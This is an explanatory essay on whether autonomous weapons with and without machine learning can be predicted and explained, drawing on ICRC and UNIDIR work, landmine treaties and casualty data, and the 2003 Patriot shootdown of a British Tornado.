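# Predictability and Understandability of Autonomous Weapons With and Without AI

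## The claim and the terms it depends on

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons, including landmines and the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, have existed for decades. Most contain no artificial intelligence (AI). A pressure plate, or a short program with thresholds that an engineer wrote, triggers them. For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have debated limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Much of that debate is about whether the people who use an autonomous weapon can foresee what it will do and explain afterwards why it did it.

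Two institutions have written about this at length: the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Their publications make three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the plainest version of the argument that weapons without AI already have effects their users cannot foresee. It says that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to a degree because something in its surroundings triggers it, and that even rule-based software has unpredictable effects when the task is complex and the environment varies. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's studies, agree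 that unexpected actions can arise in all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

According to the ICRC, machine learning adds uncertainty about the process inside the weapon to the uncertainty about its surroundings, and could make the problem of human control "exponentially" worse. The ICRC drew on a two-day expert meeting in June 2018, further research and experience with civilian machines such as self-driving cars, but no measurement supports the word "exponentially". UNIDIR's researchers are more cautious. Spazian and colleagues write that hidden interactions between parts of a system "may be more likely" where it relies on machine learning, and UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable outcomes.

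The remaining claim is about people. In its questions and answers on military AI, the ICRC warns that AI could raise the pace and scale of warfare and reduce human control over force. Staff under time pressure may approve a machine's suggestions without checking them properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The ICRC also acknowledges that the same tools, used carefully, could help, for instance by collecting information about where civilians are. Nobody can settle whether the tools will help or harm by inspecting the software, because a program whose makers can foresee every output might still produce more proposals than the staff can examine.

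### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an ICRC position paper, defines an autonomous weapon system by its function, which is to select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the environment (heat, light, movement, weight, sound, a radio signal). It attacks when the measurements match a "target profile", a generalized pattern such as the infrared signature, shape or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows what sort of thing the weapon will attack, but not which particular thing, or exactly when and where.

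The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition. The same functions of identifying, selecting and engaging a target appear in the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva.

The definition excludes many systems that look autonomous, such as a missile that locks on to a target a person chose, or an armed drone that flies itself while its crew decides what to hit. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or plans while a person decides on the attack. In a 2017 count that the ICRC cites, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, though it did not present the count as exhaustive. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition. Another 50 recognised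 targets automatically but left the attack to a human operator.

Some object to a definition this wide. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that it covers both purely mechanical devices and the most sophisticated AI, and that, read strictly, it could include a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. They still keep its functional core and propose adding qualifiers for each purpose, such as the level of autonomy or whether the weapon targets people or objects. They criticize narrower definitions more strongly. The UK Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that Britain had no such weapons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's 2022 definition requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach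 a goal. Lundgren and Wood reply that such a weapon could hardly pass the testing that the law requires, so the definition already assumes that autonomous weapons are unpredictable.

That objection matters a good deal when comparing weapons with and without AI, because a definition limited to adaptive machines would exclude mines and older air-defence guns, leaving no baseline for measuring what AI adds.

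Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, go further and doubt that autonomous weapons form a class at all, since engineers can build autonomous functions into almost any weapon. They would have regulators ask which functions run without a person and which programming technique each function uses. Those are two separate questions, and the answers combine freely:

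| | No machine learning | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapon attacks without further human action** | An anti-personnel mine: enough weight on the fuse sets it off | A munition that searches an area and strikes whatever its learned classifier labels a target |
| **A person decides on each attack** | A remotely piloted drone whose crew finds and chooses the target on video | Software that proposes targets from surveillance data for an officer to accept or reject |

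The same software can belong in either of the right-hand cells. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of an object identifier that wrongly flags someone as carrying a weapon because of a flaw in its training data or in the patterns it learned. A human reviewer who actually looks at the video will see that there is no weapon. But if the identifier controls an autonomous weapon, the same mistake can lead to an attack because no one has a chance to catch it.

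### How a rule and a learned classifier reach "target"

Suppose a gun protects a base from rockets, and its radar measures the speed, angle of descent and echo size of each object in the air. The figures in this example are invented.

In rule-based software, an engineer writes the conditions and thresholds. For example, an air-defence gun's software might treat an object as a target if it travels at between 300 and 1,000 metres per second and descends at more than 20 degrees. The gun would fire at an object travelling at 620 metres per second and descending at 40 degrees, but not at one travelling at 900 metres per second and descending at 10 degrees, because the angle is too shallow. Anyone who can read the two conditions can work out the output for any speed and angle in advance, and can say afterwards which condition determined it. The ICRC similarly describes existing air-defence software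 as checking speed and trajectory.

Machine learning means that a system derives its decision rule from data. The developers collect thousands of old radar tracks and label each one "rocket" or "other". They also choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. In one of the simplest versions the program multiplies each measurement by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum *z*, and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program scores the tracks, compares the scores with the labels, shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. Suppose that it ends here:

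*z* = 0.9 × (speed in hundreds of m/s) + 0.6 × (angle in tens of degrees) − 0.8 × (echo in m²) − 5

The developers set the gun to fire at any object that scores above 0.9. With an echo of 0.1 square metres, the object at 620 metres per second and 40 degrees gives *z* = 2.9 and a score of about 0.95, so it counts as a target, as it did under the rule. With the same echo, the object at 900 metres per second and 10 degrees gives *z* = 3.62 and a score of about 0.97, so it is now a target too, because its high speed makes up for its shallow descent. That trade-off came from the examples rather than from an engineer, and it may be right or wrong.

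The developers here chose the formula, the examples and the firing threshold, but not the weights. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) makes the same observation about machine learning in general and links it to the opacity of the results. This model has only three weights and a constant, so a patient reader could still draw the boundary between "target" and "other". Models that classify camera images are harder to interpret. A hand-written rule for a thermal image might look for a hot patch between four and eight metres long. A neural network, the usual technique for learned image recognition, passes thousands of pixel values through many layers of weighted sums, and its weights can number in the millions. No single weight represents a gun barrel or a caterpillar track, and the network outputs a label without giving a reason. Not all learned models are this opaque. The ICRC distinguishes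 such black boxes from learned models with an organised structure that a user can at least interrogate.

The ICRC also contrasts machine learning with "deterministic" software, but that word can mislead because a trained model can be deterministic too. The ICRC notes that in most civilian applications, training stops before deployment. The weights then stay fixed, so the formula above gives the same score for the same reading every time. But nobody can tell from a large network's weights how it will score a reading unlike those in its tests. Some systems keep learning in use, and these can give a different score even when a reading is repeated.

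### What counts as AI

Whether a given weapon is "without AI" depends partly on how AI is defined. In its 2019 report, the ICRC counts expert systems, elaborate programs of hand-written rules, as a form of AI. In its more recent questions and answers, it writes that air-defence systems generally use "simple, rule-based software rather than AI". Both statements can be true if elaborate rules count as AI and simple ones do not, but the ICRC does not say how many rules a program needs to qualify. The boundary has also moved over time. People once regarded aircraft autopilots as intelligent but now regard them as merely automated.

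Conn and colleagues instead use "AI" to mean learning-based techniques, which they describe as the most common current meaning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticizes both policymakers and machine-learning researchers for leaving the distinction between conventional and AI-powered autonomous weapons poorly defined, and argues that AI-powered weapons need to be treated separately.

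From here on, "AI" means machine learning unless the text says otherwise. This definition draws a clear line between decision rules that people wrote and those that a system derived from data. A drawback is that a program with ten thousand hand-written rules counts as "no AI" even if no operator could follow it. The ICRC calls rule-based algorithms relatively transparent, but this assumes access to the source code, and a soldier at a console usually has neither the code nor the time to read it.

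### Reliability, predictability and understandability

The ICRC defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails to do what its designers intended. It defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in given circumstances of use, including the effects that result. The ICRC considers a weapon predictable in the narrow sense if the user knows how it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if the user knows what the outcome of activating it will be.

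The ICRC's example is a loitering munition that attacks radars. It is a cross between a missile and a drone, and it circles over an area until it picks up a signal. It may detect the specified radar signature and dive on it every time, which makes it reliable, and attack nothing else, which makes it predictable in the narrow sense. Yet the user does not know which radar it will find, where or when the attack will happen, or whether civilians will be nearby. Similarly, the user of an anti-personnel mine knows what will trigger it but not who the victims will be.

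Broad predictability therefore depends on where, for how long and for what task a weapon is used, not on its design alone. Much of the predictability of a ship's anti-missile gun, for example, comes from the empty sea around it. The ICRC lists the environment, the weapon's interaction with it and the complexity of the task as factors, and recommends limits on area and duration for this reason. Armed forces already apply many such limits. The ICRC observes that, mines aside, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene.

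On this account, machine learning worsens narrow predictability. It should also worsen broad predictability, as the ICRC's two examples help to show. The user of the anti-radar munition at least knows the target profile. With a learned classifier, the effective profile is whatever the weights accept, and the user can infer it only from the label on the training data and some test results. The user is therefore uncertain about what counts as a match as well as where a matching object will turn up.

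How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) accepts that systems with machine learning can be very unreliable, but argues that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. It also questions what a demand for "predictability" requires, and doubts that focusing on it will prevent many terrible outcomes. The argument about reliability is compatible with the ICRC's position, since a narrow range of behaviour is one of the constraints the ICRC wants. The objection that "predictability" is vague is stronger, because there is no agreed unit for broad predictability, although tests can measure a failure rate.

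UNIDIR's main contribution is on understandability, which means how well a person can grasp how a system works and why it produced a given result. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. He then asks what level of each quality is appropriate for a given use, and how anyone could guarantee it. Summarising that study a year later, Spazian and colleagues write that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on things outside the machine, including how well the particular person can understand it and the environment. For example, the engineer who wrote the rocket rule understands the gun fully, while an operator using the same software who has seen only the word "target" on a screen may understand very little.

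This complicates one of the study's own proposals. The online summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists among its recommendations a common taxonomy and standardized metrics for grading both qualities. If understandability varies with the person and the setting, a grade would have to specify both, for example "operators with this training, over open water". That seems workable, but such a grade would be much more detailed than a single number on a data sheet.

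An autonomous weapon also needs to be understandable after an attack. Spazian and colleagues note that investigators have to establish why the weapon behaved as it did, and whether those responsible reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Even if the weapon performed as expected in every trial, investigators may have only a score to examine.

A weapon can be reliable, predictable or understandable without being either of the other two, as three hypothetical examples show. A munition with a well-trained neural network searches a wide area and correctly recognises armoured vehicles 99 times in 100. It is reliable, but nobody can foresee which vehicle it will hit or explain why it selected that one. A ship's gun with a similar network operates in a closed stretch of sea where only incoming missiles can trigger it, and its loading mechanism jams one time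 in five. It is unreliable and nobody can explain its classifications, but it is predictable because its user can foresee what it will shoot at, when, and roughly how often it will fail. An old mine with a corroded pressure fuse is easy to understand, but it is unreliable because it often fails to go off, and unpredictable because no one knows who will step on it.

Article 36, a disarmament organisation, argues that users will lose predictability if they don't sufficiently understand a system. Experience can substitute for that understanding, as it does with the ship's gun, as long as conditions stay as they were in the trials. When conditions change, a user who knows only the track record has to guess, whereas knowing the mechanism would let them reason about the new case. Article 36's argument is therefore strongest where the environment is least controlled, as it often is on a battlefield.

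Published sources do not always distinguish predictability from understandability. The ICRC now calls for a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, which it describes as those that do not allow a user to understand, predict and explain their functioning and effects. It mainly means weapons with opaque AI. But the user of a mine can understand and explain how it works and still be unable to predict its effects.

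## Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions

Mines are among the easiest weapons to understand, so they are a good test of whether knowing how a weapon works is enough to predict its effects. The ICRC also counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons. These are shells and bombs whose sensors scan for a vehicle as they fall, and like mines, they do not need AI.

### How they detect and attack

The common type of anti-vehicle mine lies buried under a pressure plate that rests on a stiff spring. When a wheel or track presses down hard enough, the spring gives way and drives a striker into a detonator. The detonator sets off a small booster charge, which sets off several kilograms of explosive under the vehicle. Designers usually set the spring to give way above 100 kilograms, so that a person on foot will not normally trip it. Other models have a rod that the hull pushes over, or a magnetic sensor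 that responds to a large mass of steel. In every version, the target profile consists of one or two physical quantities, and a loaded bus or a tractor with a trailer exceeds the threshold just as a tank does.

A naval influence mine reacts to a ship without touching it. A ship, submarine or aircraft lays the mine, often on the seabed in shallow water, and it arms after a preset delay. Its sensors measure how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, how loud the engines and propellers are, and in some models the slight drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. The firing circuit compares these readings with stored thresholds and detonates the charge if the right readings arrive within a set time of one another. Many of these mines also have a ship counter, which lets a chosen number of matching vessels pass so that a minesweeper cannot clear the channel in one run. With the counter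 set to five, the mine explodes under the sixth matching ship. The navy that laid the mine knows this rule, but the traffic determines which ship is sixth.

Some sea mines are more selective. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of government representatives and independent experts, describes the American Mark 60 CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule tethered to the seabed. The CAPTOR, now out of service, released its torpedo when the sounds its sensors picked up matched stored submarine signatures. A speaker at the meeting said that well-developed signature libraries would help ensure that such weapons did not sink civilian ships. The speaker also said that nobody can communicate with these mines once they are in place. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, and others stay active until the battery runs out.

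Sensor-fuzed munitions work much faster than mines. Artillery crews fire the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS from ordinary 155-millimetre guns at an area where they expect armoured vehicles. A fuze opens the shell above that area and releases two submunitions, which descend under parachutes in SMArt and on small wings in BONUS. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep a spiral over a patch of ground roughly 200 metres across. SMArt combines infrared sensing with millimetre-wave radar, while BONUS combines infrared with a laser that measures the height of objects. If the readings match the stored profile of an armoured vehicle, the submunition detonates, and the explosion turns a metal dish into a fast slug that strikes the thin armour on the vehicle's roof. A submunition that detects no match destroys itself.

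The American BLU-108 does something similar on a larger scale. It is a canister, and a single bomb releases ten of them. Each canister slows under a parachute, then a rocket motor lifts and spins it, and it throws out four disc-shaped warheads, each with an infrared sensor. One bomb can therefore carry out up to forty separate attacks, and the pilot does not choose any of the target vehicles.

A strike by any of these weapons is usually easy to explain afterward. If a bus sets off a pressure-activated land mine, investigators know the bus was heavy enough to trigger it. Influence mines are harder to explain because navies keep their settings secret, but anyone who has the settings can say why the mine went off. Mines therefore support the idea that simple weapons have effects nobody can foresee, but not that nobody can explain those effects.

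### The gap between activation and strike

The person who lays the mine or fires the shell makes the last human decision. According to the ICRC, that person does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, precisely when and where it will happen, or who else it will harm.

The law of armed conflict requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon they can only do so before activation, since by definition it needs no human action afterwards. The ICRC concludes that the attack begins at activation, when the user must be satisfied that every strike that could follow will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes after activation. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. It supports its own view by citing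 Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, which applies several of the rules on attacks from when someone places a mine.

If "every strike" is read literally, no sensor with an error rate above zero could meet the standard. The words "reasonably foreseeable" make the standard more workable, because it then depends on what is likely to pass the sensor and whether the user could have known.

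An artillery officer might object that all weapons have such a gap. An ordinary shell can spend half a minute in the air, and a child may run into the target area in that time. That is true, but the gunner has chosen the spot and the moment, and can look at that spot and judge who is likely to be there. The ICRC grants that some of the difficulties may exist with such weapons too, though not to the same degree. What the user settles in advance differs from weapon to weapon:

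| Weapon | What the user settles | What stays open | How long the sensor is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary artillery shell | Place and time | Whether someone moves into the target area | No target sensor |
| Sensor-fuzed shell | A patch of ground, and the time to within a minute or so | Which vehicle in the patch | Seconds |
| Naval influence mine | The stretch of water and the settings | Which ship, and when | Weeks, or until the battery runs out |
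| Buried pressure mine | The exact place | Which vehicle, and when | Often years |

The ICRC argues that changes which upset the user's original judgement become larger and more likely as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and the situation becomes more fluid. Little can change before impact when a BONUS shell is fired at a tank column that an observer can see, whereas a pressure mine may still be active after the war ends.

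### The same sensor on two roads

A hypothetical example shows how much a mine's effects depend on the traffic that passes it. Suppose its sensor triggers on 95% of the lawful targets that pass and on 2% of all other objects, and soldiers replace each mine that explodes, so there is always one in place.

Near the front, half of the passing objects are lawful targets. Out of 1,000 objects, the 500 lawful targets trigger 475 strikes and the other 500 objects trigger 10, so about 98% of the strikes (475 out of 485) hit a lawful target.

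Then the front moves on, and only one passing object in a hundred is a lawful target. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are lawful targets, and 95 of those trigger a strike. The other 9,900 objects trigger 198 strikes, so now only about 32% of strikes (95 of 293) hit a lawful target.

The general formula is

share of strikes that hit a lawful target = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

where *p* is the proportion of passing objects that are lawful targets, *a* is the rate at which the sensor triggers on lawful targets (0.95 here), and *b* is the rate at which it triggers on everything else (0.02). This is Bayes' theorem, and doctors use the same arithmetic to work out why most positive tests for a rare disease can be false alarms.

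The device has the same sensor, thresholds and error rates on both roads. A lawful target is 47.5 times as likely to set it off as any other object (0.95 divided by 0.02). Even so, most strikes hit something else once other objects outnumber lawful targets by more than 47.5 to one, which happens when *p* falls below about 2%. A manufacturer could not put the strike share on a data sheet, because it depends on *p*, which is a property of the road.

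In practice, *b* also depends on the road. A pressure plate responds to nearly all civilian vehicles that are heavy enough and almost none of the others, rather than to a random 2% of them. *b* is therefore close to zero where civilian traffic consists of bicycles and handcarts, but may be nearly as high as *a* where it consists of buses and lorries. A rate measured on one road may not hold on another.

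Time also matters when the mix of traffic stays the same. Suppose the army has left and ten civilian vehicles a day pass a single remaining mine, each with a 2% chance (*b*) of setting it off. The chance that at least one of *n* vehicles does so is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*, which is 18% after one day, 76% after a week and more than 99% after a month. The calculation assumes that the passages are independent, which is roughly right for a buried mine if the chance depends mostly on whether a wheel happens to cross the plate.

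A larger area has much the same effect as a longer duration, because more objects come within the sensor's reach. It can also lower *p*. A patch 200 metres across, centred on a tank column, contains mostly tanks, while the surrounding district also contains farms and a main road. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, one participant suggested that autonomy might be easier at sea, where there is less clutter than on land. Another replied that this was becoming less true, because civilian vessels for scientific and industrial work now share the water. If that is right, a sea mine will become less predictable as the sea gets busier, even if its signature library stays the same.

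### What the casualty figures can show

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, recorded 6,929 casualties worldwide in 2025, the most in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* breaks the total down into 1,955 killed, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. It reports that civilians made up about 84% of the casualties whose civilian or military status could be established. In 2024, there were 6,279 casualties, 90% of them civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

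The Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) counts casualties from all kinds of mines together with those from cluster munition remnants and other explosive remnants of war, so none of these percentages gives the civilian share for anti-vehicle mines alone. The count can include a farmer killed by a shell that failed to explode in battle, which is a failure of reliability and involves no sensor selecting a target. Improvised mines killed or injured 1,530 people, more than any other single type, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, but people on foot set these off as well as vehicles.

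The civilian share of casualties from anti-vehicle mines could plausibly be higher or lower than 84%. People on foot, including many of the children and farmers in the overall count, seldom trigger these mines. But one mine under a full bus can cause dozens of civilian casualties, and the Monitor counts people rather than strikes. It also counts only recorded cases. The preliminary figures for 2025 came from 40 countries, and their compilers expected to revise them. Armies at war seldom publish their own losses, so the count probably misses more soldiers than civilians, and the true civilian share may be somewhat lower than reported.

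The Los Angeles Times reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602. Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen at the end of 2024, and civilians were returning to land that the fighting had left full of explosives. The devices already in the ground had not changed, but more people were coming near them, much as in the example of the two roads. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of the 2026 report, called it a post-war crisis and said that the returns were driving the figure.

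### How the mine treaties limited place and time

States faced this problem long before they had computers, and a 1907 Hague convention addressed it for automatic contact mines at sea. As the ICRC summarises it, the convention required designs that made mines harmless once the user lost control of them, restricted where and for what purpose navies could lay them, and required precautions to protect peaceful shipping.

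Rules for land mines came much later. States adopted a first protocol in 1980, but it soon proved inadequate, and they replaced it with Amended Protocol II in 1996. The amended protocol requires fencing, monitoring and other measures to protect civilians, and it limits how long certain mines may stay operational. It also extends the ban on area bombardment to mines. That ban forbids treating several separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective.

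These measures correspond closely to the terms of the formula. A fence raises *p*. Suppose that on the road where one object in a hundred is a lawful target, a fence and sentries keep out nine in ten of the others. Of the original 10,000 objects, 100 lawful targets and 990 others now reach the sensor. The mine strikes 95 of the lawful targets and about 20 of the others, so the lawful share of strikes rises from 32% to 83%. To get the same result without a fence, engineers would have to cut the sensor's false-trigger rate from 2% to 0.2%. A self-deactivation timer reduces *n*, the number of objects that pass while the mine is live, but it doesn't protect a bus that arrives on the first day.

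Most states decided that such measures were not enough for mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, although *b* can be high for those too. The ICRC sees this difference as part of a wider pattern in which the law protects people more strongly than objects.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but it exempts those with fewer than ten if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. SMArt and BONUS carry two submunitions each, so they meet the numerical limit. The bomb that carries the BLU-108 does not, although its sensors work in much the same way. The number of submunitions can therefore decide whether a sensor-fuzed weapon is legal under the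 convention, even where the sensors are equally good.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn from the ban on anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, though it still binds 162 states, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine has tried to suspend the treaty during its war, a step the Monitor considers unlawful. These governments evidently think the military value of mines is worth the risk. Their decisions are weak evidence about whether limits on use can make mines safe for civilians, since a state that feels threatened may accept a danger it fully recognises.

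### Is it only careless use?

Because the danger to civilians depends so much on the traffic, one could argue that the fault lies with whoever chose where to lay the mine. The law leaves room for this view by distinguishing weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which nobody may use anywhere, from indiscriminate attacks with weapons that also have lawful uses. An anti-vehicle mine in a fenced and guarded strip along a border may endanger no civilians, but laying the same mine on the way to a market would be indefensible, and the person who laid it would be responsible. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly keep other autonomous weapons within tight limits but have used mines far less restrictively, with terrible results, which gives this argument some support.

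Campaigners disagree. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls landmines "inherently indiscriminate" because nobody can deploy one so that it targets a specific person. As stated, this argument would also make a BONUS submunition indiscriminate, since nobody can aim one at a specific tank. Yet the treaty on cluster munitions allows such weapons, and few would call a shell indiscriminate when it searches a small area for a few seconds and then destroys itself.

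A better argument against the careless-use view is that even a careful user can lose control over mines after laying them. Suppose an officer mines a road which only enemy armour uses, marks the field and records every position. Six months later her army retreats, the other side takes down the markings, and the villagers come home. She made no obvious mistake when she laid the mines, but she can no longer see who is using the road or switch the mines off.

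Defenders of the careless-use view could reply that she should have expected the villagers to return, because people nearly always do. That seems right, but if it is careless to lay a mine with no time limit anywhere civilians might one day live, there are few places where anyone could lay one carefully. The objection then becomes a criticism of the weapon, or at least of versions that lack a timer or remote deactivation.

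Limits on use are therefore effective to the extent that the user can keep the traffic near the weapon roughly as it was at activation, or stop the weapon when that traffic changes. They resolve most of the concern about what will set off a sensor-fuzed shell fired at vehicles under observation. They also help considerably with a sea mine that shuts down after a few weeks in waters that shipping has been warned to avoid. For a buried mine, they depend on working timers and on fences that someone has to maintain.

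The ICRC does not accept that a self-deactivation feature alone satisfies the duty to take precautions. If it is feasible to use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, and so reduces harm to civilians, the law may require the user to do so. Timers can also fail. If they fail in 1% of 1,000 mines, ten mines stay live after the deadline, and nobody can tell which ones from the surface.

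## The Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

A pressure mine compares one quantity with one threshold, but the software of the American Patriot air-defence system has to make many comparisons to sort whatever flies within range of its radar into aircraft and several kinds of missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) quotes a definition in which an automated system follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. Patriot's software followed rules that people had written, but its crews did not know them in enough detail, and nobody had worked out every situation the rules would have to handle in the air over Kuwait.

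### How Patriot classifies what its radar detects

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with two operators, and several missile launchers. The radar detects an object repeatedly, and the computer links the detections into a "track", from which it calculates the object's speed, altitude and direction. It then compares the track with stored profiles. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast along an arc. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so it flies towards the radar. An aircraft is usually slower and may turn. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the software also takes into account where a track began and whether the object complies with airspace control orders.

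The battery also helps identify aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers. In Iraq all coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Patriot's software nevertheless treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile.

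The real thresholds are secret, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the software labels an object an anti-radiation missile if it meets four conditions: it flies faster than 200 metres per second, it descends at more than 3 degrees, its path points to within 5 degrees of the radar, and it gives no valid IFF answer. A fighter jet with a failed transponder is returning to base at 230 metres per second and starts a 4-degree descent towards a runway just beyond the battery. It meets all four conditions. With a working transponder, or after a turn of ten degrees, it would meet only three, and the label would change.

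If an engineer raised the minimum speed to 500 metres per second, the jet would no longer match, but neither would a real missile flying at 450. Bode and Watts describe this trade-off in air-defence systems generally. Designers use a broad range of target profiles because a narrow one makes the system more likely to miss a real attack.

### What the crew decides in each mode

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies tracks and proposes engagements, but an operator must authorise each launch, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew can still abort the missile in flight, which puts them on the loop. Only automatic mode makes Patriot an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Both modes use the same classification, so an error can mislead the crew in semi-automatic mode or cause a launch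 without their authorisation in automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies found its engagement rules too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

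In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to carry out each step of an engagement. Hawley reports that the Army came out of the war with too much confidence in the mode, despite anecdotal accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft. The official success rates were 79% against Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% against those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the true rate below 9%.

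Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement under way. They can watch and veto, but to use the veto well they need a reason to doubt the label on the screen, and the information displayed may not include one.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry.

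A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew interrogated the track and got no answer. Their rules of engagement let them fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they launched. The track was actually a Tornado aircraft, and the interceptor killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

The crew did not know that a coalition aircraft was on that approach. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The board uses "autonomous operation" to describe the battery's separation from headquarters,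 not its software.

The Tornado's crew also did not know that anything was wrong. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a complete loss of power might also have stopped the aircraft from answering in Mode 1.

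Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The board says about one minute. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says less than a minute, and adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and hit the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on the human side of the system, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, and Hawley mentions his only in passing.

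The label also affected how much time the crew believed it had to check whether the label was right. At 700 metres per second, a plausible speed for a missile, an object covers 25 kilometres in about 36 seconds. A jet at 230 metres per second takes about 109 seconds. According to the board, if the crew had held its fire, the software would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew.

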